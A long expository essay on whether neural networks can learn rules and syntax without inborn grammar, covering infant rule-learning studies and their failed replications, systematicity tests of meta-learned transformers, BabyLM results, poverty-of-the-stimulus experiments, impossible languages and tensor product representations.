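Altmann and Dienes (1999) made the most direct challenge in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*. They had developed their network to explain experiments on adults, who can learn sequences built from one set of elements and then recognize the same structure in another. It was a simple recurrent network with an extra layer between the input and the hidden units. After training, they froze the deeper weights and let only the earlier ones change, so the network could learn during the test to treat new syllables like old ones. They trained eight copies on ABA and eight on ABB, using Marcus's syllables.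 The networks' predictions were significantly closer to the next syllable when a test sentence followed the familiar pattern.

Marcus conceded that his team had misdescribed this network, but he doubted that it had learned the pattern. Judged by its most active output unit, the network wavered between ABA and ABB. It also needed ten passes over each test sentence and an outside device to freeze part of it at the right moment. His best objection came from an experiment in which he trained the network on ABA sentences and then gave it "wo fe wo" twice, which led it to treat "wo" like "ga" and "fe" like "ti". When he then gave it "fe wo fe", which is also ABA, its predictions were worse than for "fe wo wo", apparently because it had just learned that "wo" comes third. It had matched up two vocabularies rather than learned a relation that holds for any syllable. Marcus did not know whether babies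 would make the same mistake.

Christiansen and Curtin (1999), in *Transfer of learning*, used a simple recurrent network with no special parts. It had already learned to divide continuous speech into words, and they gave it the babies' syllables. It found word boundaries with 80 percent accuracy in sentences with the unfamiliar pattern and 75 percent in sentences with the familiar one. They suggested that this difference made the sentences with the unfamiliar pattern stand out. Marcus replied that nobody had shown the difference to be statistically significant.

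When other researchers re-ran some of these simulations in larger batches, Altmann and Dienes's network failed to match most of the babies' behaviour, and simple recurrent networks showed only a weak tendency to respond correctly. After twenty years of such models, Alhama and Zuidema judged the debate still unsettled, partly because modellers had used different criteria for success. Some compared prediction errors, while others checked whether anything in the network distinguished the two patterns. Several of the more successful networks also had a built-in repetition detector.

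### Whether babies learn the pattern

The modellers all assumed that the babies' behaviour was real. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2019) checked this by pooling 63 experiments on 1,318 babies. The average difference in looking time was 0.25 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.40. This was far smaller than the difference in Marcus's first experiment, which was more than one standard deviation by the published figures. The pattern of significant results did not look like the product of selective publication alone, and Rabagliati and colleagues concluded that babies can learn these patterns.

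The pooled results also give some evidence about how babies learn these patterns. Babies learned better from speech than from tones or shapes, but they did about as well with other meaningful things, such as faces and pictures of dogs. They also learned ABB more easily than AAB, as a learner with better memory for the end of a sequence would. A rule that relates two placeholders should be no harder to learn when those placeholders come at the beginning.

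Two larger studies have since failed to find the effect. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) repeated the original experiment as closely as possible, with the original recordings and method. It tested 96 seven-month-olds in four laboratories, twice as many babies as in all three of Marcus's experiments combined, and found no difference in looking times. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) then tested 839 babies aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, using an analysis plan submitted for review in advance. It also found no effect, with strong statistical evidence that there was none. Of the 31 groups of babies, 30 showed no sign of learning. Age, the number of languages at home and the testing method made no difference.

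Eighty-six of these babies took the test again six months later, and *Brief Report: Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?* found no evidence of rule learning in them either.

Babies may notice a pattern and not care, so a failure to look longer does not prove that they failed to learn it. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of such joint projects and concludes that the methods have limits that larger samples cannot overcome. Studies in several laboratories have measured blood flow in babies' brains instead of looking times and found responses to regular patterns in speech. But Marcus's argument rested on looking times, and the two best tests of those have produced evidence against it. Connectionists may have built some of their networks to reproduce an effect in babies that did not exist.

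The loss matters more for the question of what is innate than for the question of what people can do. Evidence from seven-month-olds was valuable because they had so little experience from which to learn the idea of repetition. Nobody doubts that adults can extend relations to new items. In an example from Marcus, someone who hears "if glork then frum" and then "glork" will conclude "frum". But adults have had many years of practice with other words, so they could have learned this ability.

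### Systematicity is not the same as getting it right

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity does not depend on experiments with babies. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, restate it with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system represents this as I(a, b, c), a relation with three places and a symbol in each. A system that builds this expression from its parts can also build I(b, a, c), "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", by combining the same parts in the same way. Likewise, the inference that replaces "Ann" with "someone" works equally well on "Bill" or "Claire". A network that represents the whole sentence as one pattern of activity may be able to represent this sentence but not the others.

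Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory that explains why no one who understands "Ann saw Bill" is baffled by "Bill saw Ann". A network that answers correctly doesn't necessarily provide that explanation. Suppose a community has a language of only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. As with Evans's hundred sentences, a mind could store them as a list and never make an error. But the list doesn't explain why everyone knows all four and nobody knows just three. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbol system.

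The symbolic explanation of systematicity is weaker than it first appears. As Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge, a theorist could write a symbolic system in which only a may fill the first place, and it would represent aRb but not bRa. Its definition would be more complicated and would need special justification, so they say that symbolic systems are systematic "by default". A connectionist could similarly answer that networks normally become systematic when trained on a language in which names appear in every position. This would explain systematicity through learning instead of through the form of the representations. The explanation works only if trained networks do behave systematically, which has to be tested by experiment.

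### Learning an invented language from a few examples

For some time, networks did poorly in these experiments. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" and "run and turn left" into sequences of actions. When the training commands were a random sample, the networks were almost perfect on the rest. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself and on the other verbs in many combinations. On commands such as "jump twice", the best networks were right about 1 percent of the time. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected this failure, which occurred in networks much larger than those of the 1980s.

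Five years later Lake and Baroni announced in *Nature* that they had met the challenge. They used a standard transformer and changed only its training. Each exercise used a tiny language for describing coloured discs. The network might receive examples showing that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a green one and "kiki" a blue one, that "dax blicket" means three red discs and that "fep blicket" means three green ones. It then had to interpret "kiki blicket". The words changed meaning from one exercise to the next, so the network could not rely on meanings stored in its weights. It had to learn how to work them out from the examples in each exercise. Lake and Baroni call the method meta-learning for compositionality. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

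In the final test, one colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, and the network had to combine it with the words for operations. Adults with no special training were right about 80 percent of the time on the same type of task. A version of the network that had also trained on people's answers did about as well and made similar errors. Another version, trained only on correct answers, appeared to be perfectly systematic. The same method nearly eliminated the errors with "jump", but Lake and Baroni reported that networks trained this way still failed when the correct output was longer than those in training.

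Goodale and Mascarenhas took the supposedly perfect version and tried it on more strings from the same test language. With English words in place of the invented ones, one such string is:

red surround blue after blue thrice

In the new string, "red surround blue after blue thrice", "surround" puts its first colour on both sides of its second, which gives red, blue, red. "Thrice" gives three blues, and "after" swaps the two halves, so the correct answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network had mastered "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which differs by one word. But across 4,320 ways of pairing words with colours, it got the new string right only 46 percent of the time, or 64 percent when the examples came in a shuffled order. If a second reading of the string is also accepted, the figures rise only to 70 and 86 percent.

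The network failed on other strings too. Of 100 strings that a program generated at random, it solved 51 under every pairing of words and colours, 24 under some pairings and 25 under none. Its accuracy also depended on which colour it had to generalize to, which should make no difference to a person who has understood the operations. With the examples in a fixed order, it was right 62 percent of the time when that colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow.

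Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with other numbers. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a disc any number of times in that range, though less well near the top, where training examples had been rarer. It could not learn "repeat nine times" or "repeat once", which only requires leaving the disc as it is. Outside the range, it failed even to copy an answer given in its examples. They also trained new networks without any operation that produced exactly four discs, and these could not reliably learn "repeat four times", although their training had included three and five.

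Nobody has tested people on these additional strings, and they would presumably make some mistakes with the longer ones. But it is hard to believe that an adult who can repeat a disc three times and five times could not repeat it four times. Lake and Baroni's claim to have produced human-like systematicity was therefore premature, whether the challenge is about explanation or only about behaviour.

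Goodale and Mascarenhas draw a wider conclusion, that networks without strong built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Their experiments cannot support so broad a claim, because they tested one small network trained only to interpret strings about coloured discs. Their only evidence about large language models is a figure from Lake and Baroni's study, in which GPT-4 solved 58 percent of the problems. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much stronger models have followed it. Russin and colleagues suggest that training on vast amounts of text is a form of meta-learning, since a model that has to continue every kind of document gets constant practice in picking up new patterns from what it has just read. If so, a narrowly trained network is a poor guide to what a broadly trained one can do.

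These failures are also of two types. The 1998 argument was about familiar operations on new items. The difference between yellow and green bears on that argument, but the failure with nine discs does not, because "repeat nine times" is a new operation on familiar items.

### How attention copies an item

The networks that Marcus studied stored everything they learned about a word in the connections to and from that word's unit. By contrast, a transformer represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a step called attention can carry the contents of that vector from one position in the text to another.

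At the current position, the network calculates a query, which works like a search term. At every position it can look back to, including the current one, it calculates a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to carry over. It compares the query q with each key kᵢ and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ)

The output is the sum of the values vᵢ, each multiplied by its weight:

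output = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Attention can copy the new word in Marcus's test sentence "a blicket is a". Suppose an earlier layer has labelled each position with the word just before it, so "blicket" is labelled "a". At the final "a", the network forms a query for the label "a". If the query matches the key of "blicket" with a score of 6 and the other three positions with a score of 0, the weight on "blicket" is e⁶ / (e⁶ + 3), or about 0.99. The output therefore comes almost entirely from the vector for "blicket", and the network predicts that word. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic described circuits of this type that transformers had developed in training, and named them induction heads.

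The calculation would be the same for "rose" or "tulip", because it selects a word by its position after "a", not by its identity. The network uses the same weights to calculate queries, keys and values for all words and positions, so learning to copy "rose" adjusts the weights it will later use to copy "blicket". The inputs are then no longer independent in Marcus's sense.

The change matters most for Marcus's experiments with earlier practice. A transformer can form a usable vector for "blicket" from a sentence such as "the bee sniffs the blicket", and it learns to copy from sentences about roses and tulips. Marcus's premises about the training space and earlier practice therefore do not hold for transformers in general. This does not affect his premise that people extend relations to new items, or his proof about the older networks.

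### New tokens

Part of the old problem survives at the output. To choose a word w, a transformer compares its final internal state h with a list of output weights u_w for that word. Training changes these weights by

Δu_w = η × (t_w − p_w) × h

where η is the learning rate, p_w is the probability the network gave to the word, and t_w is 1 if the word was correct and 0 if it was not. For a word that never occurs in training, t_w is always 0. Every adjustment therefore moves its output weights away from h, and it moves the weights of all other unused words in much the same direction. This is Marcus's output independence again. The network may copy the right vector to the right place and still be unable to produce the word.

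More recently, *To See the Unseen* traced part of transformers' difficulty with new variable names to this problem. The output weights of the unused names became nearly identical during training, so the networks could hardly tell one new name from another. Remedies that helped included resetting or freezing these weights, using more varied training data, and changing the architecture slightly to make copying easier.

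Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a similar difference between recognizing a relation and producing a new item. Their proof that transformers can learn relations among unseen symbols covers tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as "same" and "different". When the answer was an unseen symbol, as in completing "a blicket is a", standard transformers did worse as the vectors grew longer. They largely fixed this by adding one adjustable number to each attention unit so that the unit could pass a vector on unchanged. Without that number, the network has to learn from examples how to copy a vector, which is surprisingly hard for such a simple operation.

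Large language models seldom face the problem in this form because they divide text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words, instead of giving each word its own unit. An unfamiliar word such as "blicket" becomes a sequence of fragments that have all occurred many times in training, and the model repeats the word by copying the fragments in order. Hadley had considered this kind of code realistic for people.

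## How much must be built in before learning starts

A large language model that can repeat "blicket" in the right place has trained on more words than a person could hear in a thousand lifetimes. Its success shows that a network can learn English without a built-in grammar. But a child learns English from far fewer words, so a nativist can accept all of the large models' results and still maintain that children need an inborn grammar to learn from so few.

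Connectionists would like to answer with an existence proof. They would train a network with no built-in grammar on only the amount and kind of language that a child hears, then test it on a construction that children master. If the network masters it too, the construction can be learned without inborn grammar. Success would not show how children learn it, because they could be born with knowledge that they could also have learned. A failure would show even less, because a network with a different design might succeed on the same input.

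Linguists call the argument for innate structure the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky held that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one, so something inborn must exclude the rest. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they acquire syntax from text without such built-in restrictions. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald took a milder position in 2025, arguing that linguists still need their theories but that language models can help them understand how people learn and process language.

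### Fifty million words against trillions

By the age of five, children process sentence structure much as adults do and have heard about 50 million words, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. They start talking in sentences much earlier. The cognitive scientist Michael Frank put the figure for toddlers at 10 to 30 million words in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, as reported by Wilkins (2026), *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*.

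Large language models train on trillions of words. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that the models get 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. He suggested that children may need so much less because they already have some concepts when they start learning words, they can see what people are talking about, and the people around them respond to what they say. None of these explanations requires an inborn grammar, so the gap alone is not evidence for one.

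The models may also use much of their text to learn things other than grammar. In 2019 Francis Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an English speaker stores about 1.5 megabytes of information about the language, nearly all of it about words and their meanings rather than syntax. If that is roughly right, a network might need far less text to learn English syntax than to learn the vocabulary, let alone the facts in an encyclopedia.

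### Networks on a child's budget

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests this question directly. Researchers compete to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round that adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

The most common test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "these dogs bark" and "these dogs barks". A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows some of the results that Bazin and colleagues compared.

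| Network | Words in training data | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 73 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86 |

An individual person scores close to 90 percent. In the interview that Wilkins relayed, Frank said that 30 million words of training would make GPT-2 "a nonsense generator" and nothing like a child. That may be true of its conversation, but these scores suggest that networks learn a good deal of grammar from as much language as a child hears. They also learn much of it early, since ten times as many words raised GPT-BERT's score by only five points. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries beat the best of previous years, and that more computing power did not always help.

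The comparison with children favors the networks in two ways. First, the rules allow ten passes through the data, so a network with a budget of 100 million words can train on a billion, counting repeats. Second, most of the best networks learn by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides, while listeners have not yet heard the words that come next. GPT-2, which predicts each word only from the words before it, scored 75 percent even with the larger budget.

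It also doesn't seem to matter much whether networks train on the kind of language children hear. In one comparison, GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same as networks trained on as much text from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and children learn differently. The sign is weaker because not everyone agrees that children depend on speech addressed to them. Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn to talk.

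The scores fall sharply on the constructions nativists care about most. PoSH-Bench, a 2026 test, focuses on constructions from the poverty-of-the-stimulus literature. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65 percent overall but barely beat chance on question formation. Training on 50 million words did not improve its question-formation score, so the amount of data is probably not the main obstacle for those items. Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from such networks neither refute Chomsky's argument nor show that children need inborn grammar.

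### A thousand days in eight homes

BabyLM's networks train on text that is already divided into words. Marcus had complained that the input to Elman's network was also divided this way. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, removed these divisions by training networks on sound. They put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes, recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day during each child's first thousand days, and analysed the recordings of eight children. The speech around each child came to between 6 and 27 million words.

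Each child got a separate network with random starting weights. One part of each network learned to sort the sound into 20-millisecond units of 512 types. A second part, a transformer, learned to predict the next unit. The network trained on each day's speech in order, and at the end of each day it trained again on samples of earlier speech, as a rough model of what happens to memory during sleep.

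After about 15 months of simulated time, the network for a child the team calls Coral had units matching 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English. By 24 months it had learned nearly all 649 words on a checklist that parents use to report what their child understands. Across the eight children, the networks reached points on the vocabulary curve an average of 22 days before or after the child did.

The journal *Science* published the study in November 2026, as Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, reported for the Russian magazine *N + 1*. The recordings were too noisy to train on, so Raviv and colleagues had software transcribe them and a speech synthesizer read the transcripts aloud in clear female voices. The networks' training audio therefore had no background noise, such as a running tap, and no overlapping speech. The news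 report wrongly describes the networks as training on the recordings themselves.

The close match in timing is also less impressive because the researchers used each child's vocabulary record to set how often that child's network adjusted its weights, how much speech it replayed, and when its second part began to learn in earnest. A late talker's network was therefore set up to learn late. The experiments in which they varied one thing at a time are more informative. With 10 percent of Coral's daily speech, the network learned none of the checklist words. With 30 percent it learned 80 words, and with 70 percent it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all the speech.

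Replay mattered just as much. The network needed the equivalent of 25 to 30 passes through each day's speech, and with five or fewer it learned hardly any words. Coral heard about 10 million words a year, so her network trained on the equivalent of at least 250 million. The comparison is fair if babies replay speech on that scale while they sleep, but nobody has shown that they do.

"Learning a word" also means less for the network than for a child. The network counted as having learned a word if it predicted the word's sounds correctly at least 15 times, whereas parents reported which words their child understood. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) included meaning in an earlier project, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's head-mounted camera, and it learned to match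 many words with the things they refer to. Together, the two projects make it plausible that children can learn the sounds of their language and many of its words without inborn knowledge of language. Neither tested syntax, about which nativists make their strongest claims.

### "Has the boy who talked can read?"

The classic test case is the yes-or-no question. English speakers form one by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "is", to the front of the sentence, so that "The boy can read" becomes "Can the boy read?" A child who hears only short examples could infer either of two rules:

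- Linear rule: move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- Hierarchical rule: move the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause.

The two rules give the same question unless the subject contains a clause, as in "The boy who has talked can read". The hierarchical rule then gives "Can the boy who has talked read?", while the linear rule gives "Has the boy who talked can read?" Chomsky argued that children may never hear a question that distinguishes the rules, yet always choose the hierarchical one.

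In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got three- to five-year-olds to ask such questions. The children made plenty of mistakes, but never the one the linear rule predicts. Ben Ambridge and colleagues found a few of those errors in 2008, which makes it less likely that children are born with an absolute ban on them. Still, children clearly end up with the hierarchical rule, and a network meant to learn as they do should end up with it too.

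Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tried this in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023). They trained transformers and LSTMs on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations with children. LSTMs are recurrent networks that retain information for longer than Elman's could. Both kinds of network learned to predict the next word well, so they had picked up the ordinary patterns of speech to children.

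The first of two tests compared the probabilities that the networks, without further training, assigned to the correct question and to various incorrect ones. For the second, the team trained the networks further on pairs of statements and questions that were all compatible with both rules, then tested them on statements like the one about the boy who has talked. In both tests, the networks' behaviour was closer to the linear rule than to the hierarchical one.

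Yedetore and colleagues concluded that learning the right rule from text alone takes stronger biases than standard networks have. In 2024, Nur Lan and colleagues tested the same networks on rarer constructions, including questions such as "Which letter did you burn without reading?", in which one phrase is understood as the object of two verbs. The networks again did barely better than chance.

Other experiments make the failure look less general. Also in 2023, Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen trained a different kind of transformer to restore missing stretches of text. After some further training on questions, these networks tended to follow the hierarchical rule, and they needed about a tenth as much text when it was speech to children rather than web text or Wikipedia. Two years later, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers could also learn the rule from an artificial fragment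 of English if they trained by predicting the next word, though not with several other training methods. That fragment was much simpler and more regular than the speech children hear. But the transformers in these experiments had no built-in rule about auxiliaries, so Yedetore's result cannot show that learning the hierarchical rule requires an inborn grammar.

The qualification "from text alone" also matters because a child who wants to know whether a certain boy can read already has a thought in which "has talked" identifies the boy and "can read" is what the child is asking about. In 2017, Hartmut Fitz and Franklin Chang gave a connectionist model of speaking the meaning of each sentence, divided into separate propositions, and trained it to produce the words. It learned to produce nested questions without any examples of them, and some of its errors while learning resembled children's.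 On this account, children need thoughts with parts to learn these questions, but no inborn grammar for them. That fits well with Fodor's view that people think in an inner language, though a learner might also acquire structured thoughts through experience.

### Languages that nobody speaks

An inborn grammar should make some languages hard to learn and others easy. Chomsky and two colleagues argued in 2023 that language models have no such limits and learn languages impossible for humans as readily as real ones. Pinker and Prince had made a similar complaint about the 1986 past tense model, which could learn to reverse a word as easily as to copy it.

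Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, put the claim to the test in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered BabyLM's 100 million words of English in various ways and trained a small GPT-2 on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words, and in others they reversed them. In another, a marker for singular or plural came four words after the verb instead of directly after it:

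- Control: she feed S her small grey cat daily
- Counting rule: she feed her small grey cat S daily

Here S marks the verb as singular. No known language places an ending by counting words. The networks learned ordinary English most efficiently and random shuffles least efficiently. They learned the counting rule, but less readily than the control version. Futrell and Mahowald cite these results as evidence that networks have inductive biases that partly match the structure of human language.

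The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers rejected this reading in 2025, and *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) repeats his objections. He argued that randomly shuffled words have no structure to learn, so they do not form a language, possible or impossible. Where the altered versions did have structure, the differences were small, and the altered languages may simply have been more complicated. In 2020, Bowers and Jeff Mitchell had found that recurrent networks learn noun-verb agreement even in sentences with unnatural structures that people struggle with.

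In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated Kallini's procedure with more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases GPT-2 learned a language and its altered counterpart equally easily, and no measure they tried separated the real languages as a group from the impossible ones. Xiulin Yang and colleagues got a more mixed result the same year with 12 languages. GPT-2 could mostly tell a language from its own altered versions, but it again did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. The bias that Kallini and colleagues found in English is therefore at best a weak tendency.

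Reversed text is a useful case because the mathematics shows how a perfect learner would do. The probability of a three-word sentence is the same whether one builds it up from the front or from the back:

P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = P(w₃) × P(w₂ | w₃) × P(w₁ | w₂, w₃)

Suppose a language has only the sentences "cats sleep" and "dogs sleep", and they are equally common. Only the second word is predictable when the sentences are read forwards, and only "sleep" is still predictable when they are read backwards, so the total uncertainty is the same. A perfect statistical learner would therefore predict reversed English as well as English, provided that the words themselves stay intact. If a network predicts reversed English less well, the difference comes from the network's bias.

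Some networks seem to have such a bias. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained small GPT-2 models and LSTMs on normal English, on reversed English, and on a version in which the position of the negation depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. GPT-2's final prediction error on reversed sentences was up to 2.25 times its error on normal ones. The LSTMs showed almost no difference between the versions. On the BabyLM text, GPT-2 also learned the odd-or-even rule nearly as well as normal English, although that rule most clearly involves counting. Wang and Ma trained only one network per condition, so the exact figures could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two architectures deserves a larger study.

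Bolhuis and colleagues consider the human side of the comparison already settled. They cite brain-imaging experiments in which people learned invented rules. A network that includes Broca's area, a left frontal region important for language, responded differently to rules based on word position than to rules based on sentence structure. But the participants already knew a language, so the brain's response could reflect years of practice with structure-based rules as well as an inborn limit. Experiments with infants would bear more directly on innateness, but infants would be much harder to test.

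Bolhuis and colleagues also point out that children sometimes go through a stage of using constructions that the adults around them never use. The researchers see nothing similar in how language models learn, and this is a good reason to doubt that a language model is a model of a child. Their comparison of the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts required by one company's 100,000 chips is much less relevant, since it mostly concerns hardware and model size.

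Impossible languages bear on a different question than nested sentences do. A network that learns English from a child's input shows that English is learnable without an inborn grammar, even if the network would have learned backwards English just as well. But it doesn't explain why no community speaks backwards English. The reason might be the limits of human memory, or what speakers find useful to say first, as Bates and colleagues suggested with their soap bubble analogy. Ziv's results are therefore strong evidence that GPT-2 lacks some human biases, but weak evidence that children need those biases to learn the language around them.

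### Giving a network a head start

Every network has biases, so calling one "unbiased" is misleading. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), a critique of a theory about reading times, argues that when a network has only as much data as a child, its inductive bias dominates what it learns. The network's architecture, starting weights and the procedure for adjusting them determine which of the many grammars compatible with the data it settles on. The practical question is then which biases would be enough and where they could come from.

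In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths found a way to put a chosen bias into a network. They started from an existing symbolic model that learns artificial languages by Bayesian inference. Such a model begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible language before any examples arrive. This model's prior gives higher probability to languages that can be described briefly using a few basic operations, such as repetition and recursion. One possible language contains "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on, with as many b's as a's.

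The prior makes the symbolic model a fast learner, but it would be hopelessly slow on real English. McCoy and Griffiths therefore used the prior only to generate a large number of artificial languages, and had an LSTM practise learning them one after another. This is meta-learning, the general method that Lake and Baroni used for their coloured discs, though the procedure here works on the network's starting weights. For each language k, a simplified version has two steps:

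θₖ = θ − α∇Eₖ(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇E′ₖ(θₖ)

θ is the starting weights, Eₖ is the network's error on some examples of language k, and E′ₖ is its error on further examples of the same language. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error, and α and β set the size of the steps. The first line is ordinary learning, which turns the starting weights into weights for one language. The second line changes the starting weights so that ordinary learning would have led to a better result. After many languages, θ is a starting point from which the network can learn any similar language from a few examples.

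After this training, the network learned new artificial languages from about as few examples as the symbolic model, whereas a network with random starting weights needed far more. McCoy and Griffiths then trained the already trained network on the English in CHILDES. It learned much more of the language than the symbolic model could have handled, and it did slightly better than the same network with random starting weights at predicting words and on some tests of syntax.

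The advantage in English was small. Either children don't have this bias, or several million words largely make up for lacking it. The experiment matters more for showing that a network can have a strong bias towards structured languages without containing an explicit grammar.

It also makes the distinction between innate and learned less clear. The bias is innate with respect to English, since it was there before the first English word, but the network learned it by the same kind of weight adjustment as everything that followed. A nativist can compare the practice languages to evolution and say that the child is born with the resulting bias. In the terms of *Rethinking Innateness*, such a child would have inborn representations, because the bias is in the weights, even though those weights contain no English categories or rules. Marcus, who thought that machinery for variables must be innate,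 could point out that a symbolic system produced the practice languages.

The comparison with evolution is limited, though, because McCoy and Griffiths could keep the exact value of every starting weight, while human genes cannot specify every connection in the brain. Evolution would have to produce the bias with less information, such as through an architecture or a pattern of growth that makes structured languages easier to learn.

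A less elaborate head start can also help. In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues trained transformers on artificial languages with nested dependencies, like brackets that have to close in the right order, before training them on ordinary text. A model with a billion weights reached the same prediction error on ordinary text with a third less training data overall, and generalized better on tests of grammar. The artificial languages had no meaning, so whatever the model gained from them was a preference for nested structure.

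## Whether trained networks eliminate symbols or build them

A transformer that has learned a preference for nested structure may work without symbols, or it may have built its own during training. Its answers could look the same either way, so Marcus wanted eliminativists to compare a successful network's predictions and intermediate states with those of a symbolic theory.

He likewise required implementational connectionists to show that their network carries out some reasonable symbolic procedure. Without the word "reasonable", every network would pass, because a computer program can simulate any of these networks in every detail, and that program is a symbolic system. Comparing a network with a symbolic procedure is informative only if the procedure is a theory of the task itself, such as "take the stem and add -ed".

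Russin and colleagues explain that Evans thought one could in principle tell his two speakers apart by examining their internal states. This is practical with an artificial network, because researchers can read and change every number in it. But nothing in a trained network indicates which states to compare, so researchers first need an idea of what a symbol would look like in a list of numbers.

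### Storing a sentence as a list of numbers

The simplest way to combine words in a network is to add their vectors. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (4, 3) plus the vector for "chase", so the sum reflects which words were used but not who is chasing whom.

Smolensky's tensor product representations solve this by giving each position a vector as well. In this example, the subject position is (1, 1) and the object position is (1, −1). Multiplying each number in a word's vector by each number in its position's vector gives four products, which represent the word in that position. The sentence's vector is the sum of these four-number vectors. The table leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences.

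| | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Object | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two sentences now have different codes, and the words can be recovered from them. Adding the two numbers in each half of the first sentence's code gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, and halving these gives the subject, (1, 2), or "cats". Subtracting the second number from the first in each half, then halving, gives (3, 1), or "dogs". The recovery is exact as long as no position vector is a weighted sum of the others.

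Smolensky calls the positions roles and the words fillers. In Marcus's vocabulary, a role is a variable and its filler is the variable's current value. Yet no single number in (4, −2, 3, 1) stands for "cats" or for the subject, so anyone who inspected the units one at a time would find no symbols. A trained network might also store the same structure in a stretched or rotated form. The general formula allows for this:

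E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication in the example, W is a matrix that stretches and rotates the result, and b is a constant vector.

Smolensky proposed this in 1990 as a way to design networks. The learning procedures of the time seemed too weak to produce such codes by themselves, but he expected that if networks ever did learn to represent language, we would need this kind of analysis to explain how.

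### Replacing a network's states with a formula

Thirty-six years later, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks learn such codes without anyone building them in. They began with small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of each network turns the list into a vector, and the other half turns the vector into the answer. Using a method they call DISCOVER, they trained a separate model, which had to follow the formula above, to imitate the vectors. They then fed the imitations to the second half of the original network and checked whether it still gave the complete correct answer.

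The experimenters have to supply a hypothesis about what the roles are. When they defined each letter's role as its position counted from both ends of the list, the ten networks they tested were still right at least 99.98 percent of the time. Counting only from the left gave poor results, as did giving every letter the same role. They also defined each letter's role by its two neighbours, much as in the sound triples of the 1986 past tense model. That scheme did worse than positions even though it had 729 roles instead of 21, so the method does not succeed merely by having more numbers to adjust.

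The formula also cannot fit just any code. If roles are positions from the left, for example, the vector for Q M Z minus the vector for Q S plus the vector for V S must equal the vector for V M Z. An arbitrary code would not satisfy equations like this one.

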